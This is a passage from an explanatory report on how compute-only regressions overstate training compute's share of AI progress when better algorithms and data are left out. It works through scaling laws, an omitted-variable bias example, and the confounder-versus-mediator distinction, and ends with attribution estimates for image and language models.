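# How omitting algorithms and data quality biases estimates of training compute's role in AI progress

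## What does it mean to credit AI progress to training compute?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard that the research group updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training compute has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020 for frontier language models, meaning those at or near the highest capability of any model at their release. These models became far more capable over the same years, and the growth in compute may explain much of that improvement. But developers also changed the architecture, the training methods and the training text during this period, so a plot of capability against compute shows the combined effect of all these changes.

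The growth rate of training compute is fairly well established, though it depends a little on which models one counts. Epoch AI found that from 2018 on, compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year among models that ranked in the top ten by compute at their release. Larger numbers of chips contributed a factor of about 1.7 a year, longer training runs 1.5 and faster chips 1.4. A longer Epoch AI series, which starts with small vision networks in 2010, gives a growth factor of 4.4 a year.

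### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To predict the next token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training procedure then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the prediction. The total is therefore roughly 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) set out this rule for the transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

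Take Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind built in 2022 with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), which introduced Chinchilla, checked the rule against a layer-by-layer count for six smaller models. The detailed count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the rule's estimate, which is close enough for this report's purposes.

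Missing information causes much larger errors. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the notes to its database of models, even a "confident" figure may be off by a factor of 3, and a "speculative" one by a factor of about 31. The figure for GPT-4 is speculative because it rests on second-hand reports of its training time and hardware. The rule also needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, so that it counts only the active ones.

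### What a scaling law says

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's loss to the scale of its training. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on one collection of web text and found that loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and compute. When only compute was limited, the exponent was about 0.05, so each doubling of compute lowered the loss by about 3%.

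Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is never wholly predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

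The formula explains why DeepMind built Chinchilla. Its earlier model, Gopher, used about the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.993 for Gopher and 1.937 for Chinchilla, because Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss slightly while its additional training text lowers it by much more. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. On a graph with compute on the horizontal axis, the two models are almost vertically aligned.

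If a developer chooses N and D well for every budget, the part of the loss above E falls in proportion to roughly C^−0.15, where C is training compute. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that halving this part therefore takes about 90 times the compute.

Kaplan and colleagues had earlier found that ten times the compute called for a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally. The newer advice, about 20 tokens per parameter, has held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that different sets of figures for the original models' sizes disagreed by up to 15.2%, but redoing the fit with each set barely changed the ratio. Many developers now deliberately exceed this ratio, however. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that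 they train small models on far more text because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

### Better algorithms, better data

An essay in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter uses the term *software progress* for everything that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability. It has two parts, algorithmic efficiency and data quality. Algorithmic efficiency covers improvements in architecture, in the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters) and in training method, with the data held fixed. Data quality is how much capability a model gains per token. Adding tokens raises training compute directly, since D is in the formula, but improving their quality does not, because a page of spam takes as many operations as a page of a textbook. The full set of algorithms, data and settings behind a model is its *training recipe*.

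Researchers measure an improvement in the recipe by converting it into compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to rise under the old recipe to match the new one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. It is a function of compute because the gain can vary with scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculated that switching from Kaplan's balance of parameters and tokens to Hoffmann's gave a 1.75-fold gain for models the size of GPT-2 and a 4-fold gain at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Improvements whose gain varies with scale are called *scale-dependent innovations*.

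Multiplying training compute by the compute-equivalent gain gives *effective compute*. In an early estimate, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) put the growth in effective compute for the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018 at a factor of 7.5 million. Actual compute had grown by a factor of 300,000, so better algorithms supplied the remaining factor of 25. The baseline was scaling up 2012 models with more parameters, more data, some tuning and "nothing more clever than that".

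Effective compute depends on two choices, even though it looks like a physical quantity. The first is how to measure performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that any definition has to fix a measure, and the same change of recipe can multiply effective compute by one factor on test loss and another on a coding benchmark. The second is what counts as scaling up the old recipe. Suppose DeepMind had kept Gopher's 300 billion tokens and spent all further compute on parameters. By Hoffmann's formula, the loss could never have fallen below 1.941, so no amount of compute would have matched Chinchilla's 1.937, and the compute-equivalent gain would be infinite. If DeepMind could also have added text, the gain would be modest. The gap between the two losses is tiny and depends on the exact fitted constants, but the problem is general.

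### Controlled sweeps and historical regressions

In a controlled sweep, one laboratory trains many models with the same recipe and varies only their size and the amount of text. In one experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of several sizes at each to find the size with the lowest loss. They kept the architecture and dataset the same, so the lower losses at larger budgets were due to compute, and the slope of the fitted curve measures its effect.

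That slope still depends on the training recipe used in the sweep. Kaplan and colleagues used one learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large the adjustments are at each stage of training) for runs of every length. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made short runs look worse than necessary and contributed to the advice to favour very large models. One also can't extend the slope indefinitely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Chinchilla itself was a single run that used about 200 times the largest of those nine compute budgets.

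In a historical regression, an analyst instead collects published models from different years and developers, records the compute and capability of each, and fits a line. If the fit has no term for algorithms, data quality or release date, it is a *compute-only regression*. It costs almost nothing, and it covers the models people care about, at scales where no outsider could afford a sweep. But the recipe now varies from model to model, and it tends to be better in models with more compute, because those models tend to be newer. How much this distorts the slope depends on how closely compute and recipe quality are correlated, which the next section covers.

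There is good evidence that recipes differ enough to matter. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied 77 open models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer, such as Llama 2. Within families that kept to one recipe, their main measure of capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). But the slope and height of the line differed between families, and a regression on compute alone fits a single line to all of them.

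In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of compute only among models that shared a recipe, because compute and algorithmic innovations are so highly correlated that it is hard to attribute improvements to either. This left them with a very small sample. They had enough data for only three families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, with four models in each.

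Even Gopher and Chinchilla differ in more than the balance of parameters and text. DeepMind also changed the optimiser, the tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the mix of sources. If one laboratory changed that much between two models it meant to compare, a dataset covering dozens of developers over several years will contain far more of this variation.

### Putting capability on a usable scale

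Loss works well for comparing models within a sweep but badly across developers, because its value depends on the tokeniser and the test text. Historical regressions therefore mostly use benchmark scores, which can only range from 0% to 100%. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) observes that models bunch up near the top on easy benchmarks and near the bottom on hard ones. Fogelson and colleagues describe the usual plot of scores against the logarithm of compute as S-shaped. A straight line through the upper bend of the S would suggest that compute had stopped helping, when scores had actually levelled off because the models could already answer nearly all the questions.

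The common remedy is to convert each score s into log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), which stretches both ends of the range and turns a simple S-curve into a straight line. Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU becomes 0.41 and Chinchilla's 67.6% becomes 0.74. The same gain in log-odds would take a model from 90% to about 92.6%. Unless the analyst corrects for guessing, the conversion treats zero as the lowest expected score, although guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question.

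Converting scores to log-odds doesn't help when every recent model scores 99% on a benchmark, and few benchmarks stay useful for more than a year or two. Ho and colleagues addressed this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one index. Their method assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises from there. This puts easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

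The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows how much the slopes differ. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML, a benchmark of equal difficulty. The calculation uses neither compute nor release date. If it assumed a link with compute, the index would be useless for measuring that link. The index does assume that a single number can describe a model, which is only roughly true. In the data of Ruan and colleagues, one dimension accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models.

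### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"How much does compute matter?" can mean at least three things, and a slope that is right for one meaning may be badly wrong for another.

A sweep, or a comparison within one model family, can measure the effect of more compute with the recipe fixed. Ho and colleagues' estimate from the LLaMA families works out at about 0.39 units of their index per tenfold increase in compute. For comparison, the gap between the March 2023 GPT-4 and GPT-5 was about 1.05 units. Separate estimates for the three families range from 0.28 to 0.46, so the size of the effect is uncertain even when the method is right.

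*What share of past progress did compute cause?* Answering this requires the fixed-recipe effect, the amount by which compute grew, and a rule for assigning gains that depend on both compute and the recipe. The switch from Kaplan's balance to Hoffmann's shows why the rule is needed. Suppose a developer moves from GPT-2's scale to PaLM's and also adopts the new balance. The change of recipe is worth a factor of 1.75 if it comes first and a factor of 4 if it comes last. The difference, a factor of about 2.3, exists only because the developer made both changes, and which of them should get credit for it cannot be determined from data.

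A compute-only regression can predict capability quite well as compute grows, even if its slope is wrong as a measure of what compute does, provided software keeps improving in step with compute as it did before. There are reasons to think it might not. Epoch AI expects frontier training runs to last about nine months by around 2027, beyond which longer runs make little economic sense. If runs stop lengthening and the other two sources of compute growth continue at their past rates, growth in compute would slow to about 2.4 times a year. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that gains come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. Using the old regression to forecast capability under slower compute growth would assume that software slows in proportion, and nothing in the regression supports that assumption.

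## Why does leaving out algorithms and data quality change the compute coefficient?

When models trained with more compute also use better algorithms and data, the slope of a compute-only regression includes part of the effect of those improvements as well as the effect of compute.

### The omitted-variable formula

Let y be a model's capability in log-odds, and let c be the base-10 logarithm of its training compute, so that adding 1 to c means ten times the compute (one order of magnitude). Let a and q be the logarithms of the compute-equivalent gains from better algorithms and better data, relative to some baseline recipe. Then c + a + q is the logarithm of effective compute, and the simplest model of capability, leaving out a constant that affects no slope, is

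y = k(c + a + q) + error

Here k is the gain in log-odds from a tenfold increase in compute when the recipe stays the same. The same k multiplies all three terms because a and q are measured in units of compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this multiplicative form as conventional but misspecified, because algorithmic progress has so far mostly favoured large scales. It sets out an extreme alternative in which a better algorithm helps only once there is enough compute to use it. In that case, there is no single k to estimate. The multiplicative form is still useful here because its compute coefficient has one clear meaning, and any error in the slope comes only from omitting algorithms and data quality.

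Now regress y on c and nothing else. The least-squares slope is the covariance of c and y divided by the variance of c. Substituting the model for y gives

slope = k · Cov(c, c)/Var(c) + k · Cov(c, a + q)/Var(c) + Cov(c, error)/Var(c)

Cov(c, c) is just Var(c), so the compute term is k. The error term is zero on average if the errors have nothing to do with compute. That leaves Cov(c, a + q)/Var(c), which is the slope one would get by regressing software, a + q, on compute. Call it λ. It is the number of orders of magnitude of software progress that accompany each order of magnitude of compute in the data. So

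slope = k(1 + λ)

and the omitted-variable bias is kλ.

The general version of this result is called Cochran's formula. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) states that when a regression leaves out a variable, the coefficient on the included variable equals its coefficient in the full regression plus the missing variable's effect times the slope from regressing the missing variable on the included one. This is algebra and holds exactly in any dataset, so collecting more models of the same kind would not remove the bias. It would only give a more precise estimate of k(1 + λ).

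Only the sum a + q enters the formula, so we can calculate the bias without knowing how software progress divides between algorithms and data. This helps because *Algorithmic progress in language models* could not separate the effects of better data from those of better use of the same data. Even with a good measure of algorithms, though, data quality would still distort the slope if it rose with compute among models with equally good algorithms.

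Suppose compute grows steadily by g orders of magnitude a year and software by s. After t years, compute has risen by gt orders of magnitude and software by st, so each order of magnitude of compute has come with s/g orders of magnitude of software, and λ = s/g.

### An example with numbers

Suppose k = 1, so that ten times the compute adds 1 to the log-odds. This value is round but realistic. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimated 0.79, with a standard error of 0.19, from the scores of 809 language models on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, using a regression that also had terms for the release period and the developer.

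In a simplified example with no random error, a developer releases one frontier model a year, starting at 10²² FLOP. Each year, compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude (a factor of 4) and software by 0.5 (a factor of about 3.2).

| Year | Compute (log₁₀ FLOP) | Software gain (orders of magnitude) | Capability (log-odds) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.0 | 0.0 | −2.75 | 6% |
| 1 | 22.6 | 0.5 | −1.65 | 16% |
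| 2 | 23.2 | 1.0 | −0.55 | 37% |
| 3 | 23.8 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 63% |
| 4 | 24.4 | 2.0 | 1.65 | 84% |
| 5 | 25.0 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 94% |

Over the five years, compute rises by 3.0 orders of magnitude and capability by 5.5 log-odds, so the fitted slope is 5.5/3.0 = 1.83, which is 83% too high. The formula gives the same slope: λ = 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, and k(1 + λ) = 1.83. Suppose the developer has a model that scores 50% and trains it again with ten times the compute and the same recipe. The new model will score 73%, but the fitted slope implies 86%.

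To estimate compute's contribution, an analyst would multiply the slope by the growth in compute and get 1.83 × 3.0 = 5.5 log-odds, which is all of the progress. Compute actually contributed 1 × 3.0 = 3.0 log-odds and software the other 2.5, so compute's true share is 3.0/5.5, or about 55%. If the developer had kept the year-0 recipe but used 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have reached 56%. With the year-5 recipe and only 10²² FLOP, it would have reached 44%.

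The error also biases estimates of software progress. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, researchers typically estimate algorithmic progress as the gain in capability that compute does not explain, much as economists measure productivity as the growth in output that capital and labour do not explain. This works if k is estimated separately, such as from a controlled sweep. With k = 1, the total gain equals 5.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and subtracting the 3.0 of actual compute leaves 2.5 for software. With the fitted k of 1.83, the total gain equals only 3.0, which leaves nothing for software. The analyst would conclude that software had not improved over the five years, when it had improved about 300-fold.

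The growth rates in the example are close to published ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* used a doubling time of about 6 months for physical compute and estimated a software doubling time of 8.4 months, based on models from 2012 to 2023. These figures give λ = 6/8.4 = 0.71. The 95% confidence interval for the software doubling time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so λ could be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.33.

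This assumes that every model lies on the trend line, but real datasets also contain small models released alongside the large ones. If these small models use the same recipe as the large ones, they weaken the link between compute and software, and λ becomes s/g multiplied by the share of the variance in c that release date accounts for. With a share of 30%, the slope in the example would be 1.25 instead of 1.83. The share may well be low in broad datasets. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, which cover about two and a half years, models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as models at the 5th. Even fivefold annual growth would raise compute only about 50-fold over that period. The bias is therefore likely to be worse in a regression on frontier models alone than in one that includes all models.

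### Why a good fit doesn't reveal the problem

R-squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that the fitted line accounts for. In the example it is 1 because the line passes through all six points, but the slope is still 83% too high.

To see how this can happen, split software into a part that follows compute and a part that doesn't: a + q = λc + u. Then

y = k(1 + λ)c + ku + error

The part of software that causes the bias, λc, is included in the slope of the fitted line, so only u and the error show up as scatter around it. If software followed compute more closely, u would shrink and R-squared would rise, but the bias would be as large as before. A plot of the residuals wouldn't show the bias either, because least squares makes them uncorrelated with compute whatever the true slope is.

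Testing the regression on models that it was not fitted to has much the same weakness, because those models come from the same history. *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared about 90 versions of its scaling law by leaving out one observation at a time and predicting it from the rest. The preferred version had an R-squared of about 0.91 on the held-out data, and alternatives in which the scaling exponents differ or change over time typically reached 0.88 to 0.91. But pooling the estimates from the ten best versions gave a 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months for the time software progress takes to double effective compute. Predictive accuracy could therefore barely distinguish between very different rates of software progress.

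### What happens when one adds the release date

An obvious remedy is to add release date to the regression and let it stand in for software:

y = B · c + D · t + constant

If everyone who releases a model at time t has an equally good recipe, and software improves steadily, the correct coefficients in the example are B = 1 and D = 0.5. But we can't identify them from the six models in the table. The models' compute is an exact function of the date, so any pair of coefficients with 0.6B + D = 1.1 fits them perfectly. These pairs include B = 1.83 with D = 0, and B = 0 with D = 1.1, which would mean that compute contributed nothing.

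Suppose that in year 5 the developer also releases a small model, trained with the newest recipe on 10²³ FLOP. Its log-odds are 0.75, so it scores 68%. The all-compute coefficients predict 29% for this model and the all-date coefficients predict 94%. Only B = 1 and D = 0.5 predict 68%. We could not determine the coefficients from the six models on the trend, but we can after adding this one because it is off the trend.

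*Linear Model and Extensions* shows that B equals the slope of y on the part of c that the date doesn't predict, a general result called the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. The estimate therefore depends on models with unusually much or unusually little compute for their time, and these may be unusual in other ways. The small model, for instance, might owe some of its score to distillation, which means training on a larger model's outputs. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis for this kind of reason, but they point out that developers often don't disclose which models they distilled.

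The estimate also becomes imprecise. If date predicts compute with an R-squared of R², the variance of B is

Var(B) = σ² / (n · Var(c) · (1 − R²))

where σ² is the variance of the errors and n is the number of models. As *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) emphasises, this variance can grow without limit as R² approaches 1, even in a large dataset. A correlation of 0.9 between compute and date multiplies it by about 5, and a correlation of 0.99 multiplies it by about 50. In the latter case an analyst would need 50 times as many models to get the precision that uncorrelated data would have given.

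When compute and date rise together, a B that is too high usually comes with a D that is too low, and vice versa. Both errors push the estimate of software progress in the same direction, because the yearly growth of software is D/B. In the example, B = 1.2 would go with D = 0.38 and put software growth at 0.32 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.5. B = 0.8 would go with D = 0.62 and put it at 0.78. A 20% error in the compute coefficient therefore leads to a 37% or 55% error in the estimate of software progress.

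Even a precise estimate may be biased, because developers differ in the same year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, derived the resulting error for the amount of training data, and the algebra is the same for compute. Let h be the amount by which a developer's recipe is better than the average for its date. In a large sample, B approaches

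k × (1 + Cov(c, h) / variance of c left after date)

When date predicts compute well, the denominator is small, so even a weak link between compute and recipe quality can bias the coefficient a lot. Suppose c has a variance of 1, date accounts for 90% of it, and Cov(c, h) is 0.03. These differences between developers would add 3% to the slope in a compute-only regression, but 30% once date is included. Including date still removes the much larger bias from the common trend, but the remaining bias is harder to judge. Its direction depends on whether the developers with the most compute have better or worse recipes than their rivals.

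### When the bias is positive, zero or negative

Since k is positive, the bias kλ has the same sign as λ. It is positive if larger training runs used better recipes, as they usually do when a dataset follows the frontier over several years. Ho and colleagues expected this bias when they fitted one slope to all models instead of fitting it within families, and they warned that the result was likely to be too high.

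The bias is zero if recipe quality is unrelated to compute, as in a controlled sweep. It could also be zero among published models on tasks where newer recipes add little. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the score that the better models reach at each level of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, the curves from earlier models still held for later ones, with an error below 2%, but in mathematical reasoning the attainable score kept rising at the same compute. A compute-only regression should therefore be more biased in mathematics than on those four benchmarks. However, a stable curve doesn't prove that λ is zero, because if the larger models had the better recipes in every year, the curve would stay in place and still be too steep.

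The bias is negative if better recipes went into smaller models. Suppose a sample contains only models that score 50%. They all have the same effective compute, so a model with ten times better software must have used a tenth of the compute. Then λ = −1 and the estimated slope is zero, so compute appears to have no effect.

Data from Mertens and colleagues show something close to this. They tracked the smallest models to score at least 15% on MMLU-Pro after correcting for guessing. Google's Flan UL2 scored 16.6% with 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's later Minitron 4B scored 18.0% with 10^21.4, about a fiftieth as much. A line through these two points slopes downwards, as if more compute made models worse. This reversal of sign is an example of Simpson's paradox. Errors in the compute figures can also make the slope too low, even when λ is zero.

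### Confounder or mediator

Calling kλ a bias assumes that the right answer is k. Whether it is depends on why software improved as compute grew.

Compute and software may have had a common cause. Investors put more money into AI, and developers spent some of it on larger clusters and some on researchers who found better algorithms. Or a developer got good results from a new method in small experiments and then decided to use it in a large training run. Whitfill thinks developers plausibly choose their compute this way. In these cases software is a *confounder*: it raises capability and is correlated with compute, but compute didn't cause it. A developer that bought more compute and changed nothing else would gain only k per order of magnitude, so the extra slope is an error.

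The other possibility is that compute produced the better software. Researchers need compute to test ideas, so more compute may lead to more experiments and better algorithms. Software is then a *mediator*, a factor through which compute acts, and the extra slope is part of compute's full effect, k(1 + λ).

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) explains that adding a confounder to a regression removes omitted-variable bias, while adding a mediator biases an estimate of the total effect because it blocks one of the channels through which the effect travels. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for researchers in physics education, illustrates the mediator case with simulated data. A variable X has a direct effect of 0.35 on Y and an indirect effect of 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13 through a mediator Z. Regressing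 Y on X alone correctly estimates the total effect, 0.48, and adding Z correctly estimates the direct effect, 0.35.

The same goes for 1.83 and 1 in the example, and the six models in the table would look identical in either case. k is close to what *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) calls a controlled direct effect, the change in an outcome when one variable changes and the others stay at chosen values. A developer can use it to estimate what a larger run would achieve with a given recipe.

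Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which software is purely a mediator. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of the tasks (in human working time) that an AI agent completes half the time. With C for training compute and A for the multiplier from better algorithms, their equation is

log(time horizon) = α + γ log A + γ log C

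This has the same form as the equation for y, with γ in place of k. They then assume that algorithmic progress depends on the compute developers spend on experiments, and that new ideas may get harder to find. Eventually, algorithms grow r times as fast as experimental compute, where r is constant. If experimental and training compute grow in proportion, the total effect of compute is γ(1 + r). This is the same formula as for the omitted-variable bias, but here the whole effect is causal, so halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of log time horizon. If software were only a confounder, it would keep improving at its old pace when compute growth slowed.

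Whitfill and colleagues call their assumption contestable. They also tested one implication of their theory, that γ is constant, on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. After they allowed each family and benchmark its own level, a single slope accounted for about 91% of the remaining variation in log time horizon. This supports a constant γ, but as they acknowledge, other theories with a constant γ would pass the same test. The result provides no evidence about r, because the recipe doesn't change within a family.

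An appendix adds researchers' labour as another contributor to algorithms, so only part of the software gain is due to compute. If compute caused half of the software growth in the example, its total effect would be 1 + 0.5 × 0.83 = 1.42. The remaining 0.42 of the fitted slope of 1.83 would be bias.

Any indirect effect of compute, through better algorithms and data, comes from the experiments of a whole laboratory or the whole field over months or years. A training run that starts tomorrow with ten times the planned compute will still use today's recipe, so its expected gain is k even if past compute produced every improvement in that recipe. A regression that controls for release date compares models of the same period, so it also estimates k. Its date coefficient covers all field-wide software progress, including any that came from growth in experimental compute. In the example, that coefficient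 is 0.5 log-odds a year, and anywhere from none to all of it might be an indirect effect of compute.

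## What share of progress do regressions give compute once release date is included?

When researchers included release date in regressions for image classifiers and language models, their estimates of compute's share of progress ranged from about a third to more than 100%. Much of that spread comes from which models they compared and what they divided into shares.

### Software progress at a fixed score

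The first well-known attempt, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used retraining experiments instead of regression. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much compute later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. They retrained popular architectures from open-source code and counted the operations each one needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To reach it, a model had to include the correct label in its top five guesses for 79.1% of the images.

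EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. The required compute therefore halved about every 16 months over seven years. Hardware following Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient in that time.

The factor of 44 depends on details of the setup. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule of the newer models, which often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold. Overall, they expected their method to understate software progress because it starts counting only once a capability exists, so it leaves out AlexNet's own large advance on earlier systems.

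Because this design holds the score fixed, it measures software progress without estimating the effect of compute. For the same reason, it can't give compute's share of progress, which also depends on how much AlexNet's own recipe would have improved with more compute.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) pointed out in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the result also depends on the accuracy target. An old recipe can reach an easy target with a little more compute, but it may need an enormous amount to reach a hard one. In their fitted model, the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy (counting only the first guess), every 6.7 months for 80%, and every 0.7 months for 88%, so the problem is mostly confined to the top of the range. Hernandez and Brown had also checked a second target, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, and got a halving time of 17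 months instead of 16.

### A date term for image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu took over a hundred published ImageNet models and fitted accuracy as the product of two S-curves, one for compute and one for the number of training images. Each curve also has a date term. For the compute curve, the fitted expression is

0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

where compute is relative to AlexNet's. The yearly growth of software (D/B in the previous section) is 0.159/0.154 = 1.03 in natural logarithms, so a model released a year later performs as if it had 2.8 times the compute. That is a doubling of effective compute every 8 months. Averaging over resampled versions of the dataset gave 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

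The interval is wide partly because the dataset is small and consists mostly of recent models. Erdil and Besiroglu had to add prior assumptions that pull the coefficients towards zero. Without them, the coefficients for data took unrealistic values in about 5% of the resampled datasets. The date term in the data curve was small and not statistically significant, which suggests that better software acted mostly like extra compute rather than extra images.

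### Dividing a gain between two causes

In a model that is additive in log-odds, each factor's contribution is its coefficient times its change. This doesn't work when the model is a product of two S-curves, or when contributions are measured in percentage points of accuracy, because each factor's contribution then depends on the order in which the factors are changed.

The first three years of the simplified example in the previous section show the problem. Compute rises by 1.8 orders of magnitude and software by 1.5, and the score rises from 6.0% to 63.4%. The score would be 27.9% with the new compute and the old software, and 22.3% with the old compute and the new software.

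| Order of changes | Gain from compute (points) | Gain from software (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 21.9 | 35.5 |
| Software first | 41.1 | 16.3 |
| Average | 31.5 | 25.9 |

Whichever change comes second produces the larger gain, because it starts from a steeper part of the S-curve. Compute's share is therefore 38% if it comes first and 72% if it comes second. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. By this measure, compute accounts for 31.5 of the 57.4 points, or 55%. With three factors, there are six possible orders.

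In log-odds, compute contributes 1.8 of 3.3 in either order, which is also 55%. The close agreement is partly due to the numbers chosen, but Erdil and Besiroglu also found that their shares barely changed when they repeated the calculation in log-odds.

The Shapley value solves only the problem of order. It divides the gain that a fitted model predicts, so any error in the coefficients carries over into the shares. It would assign compute 100% of the gain with the all-compute coefficients from the previous section and 0% with the all-date coefficients.

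### From AlexNet to GPT-3

Of the improvement between AlexNet and ViT-e, a very large vision transformer, Erdil and Besiroglu attributed 44% to compute, 42% to algorithms and 15% to data. Epoch AI rounds the overall result to 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. "Data" here means the number of images. If the images also became more useful for training, the date terms absorbed that improvement, so it counts as algorithmic.

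*Algorithmic progress in language models* extended the method to text. Its dataset contains 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023, tested on how well they predict Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of mostly newspaper text. The fit starts from Hoffmann's formula and multiplies each term by a factor that shrinks with the release date:

L = (A/N^α) · e^(−at) + (B/D^β) · e^(−bt)

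Here t is time in years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which software reduces the two parts of the loss. A newer model therefore performs as if it had more parameters and more training tokens than it does. The main version leaves out the irreducible loss E because the data were too noisy to estimate it reliably.

The result was the 8.4-month doubling time that the previous section used to calculate λ = 0.71, the amount of software progress per order of magnitude of compute. When compute and software both grow steadily, compute's share of the gain in log-odds is 1/(1 + λ), or 58%. The uncertainty in the doubling time puts this share between 43% and 70%. The paper's own illustration gives the same 58%. From 2014 to 2023, compute grew about a million-fold and software added the equivalent of another factor of 22,000, so compute supplied 6.0 of 10.3 orders of magnitude.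 However, the factor of 22,000 is extrapolated from the trend, and no comparison in the dataset shows a software gain of even 10,000. The paper estimates that the transformer architecture alone contributed a factor of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7, which is about a fifth of the software total on a logarithmic scale.

The Shapley shares from the same fit are higher for compute, at 60% to 95%. The table gives examples for images and text. For text, scaling means more parameters and tokens, which together make up training compute. For images, it combines the shares for compute and number of images.

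| Models compared | Scaling | Software |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → ResNet-50 | 35% | 65% |
| AlexNet → ViT-e | 58% | 42% |
| ResNet-50 → ViT-e | 66% | 34% |
| Recurrent network (2012) → LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) → GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) → GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

The shares vary because the software contribution depends on the time between two models, while the scaling contribution depends on how much larger the second one is. GPT-2 came out only a year after the transformer in the last row and was far larger, so scaling accounts for nearly all of the estimated progress between them. Models often become well known partly because they were unusually large for their time. The 58% describes the trend, rather than a jump between two particular models as a figure like 95% does.

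The trend figure also needs careful interpretation, because compute grew as algorithms improved in this dataset. Developers may also have given more compute to models with better training recipes, a selection problem that a later section covers.

### A regression on 809 language models

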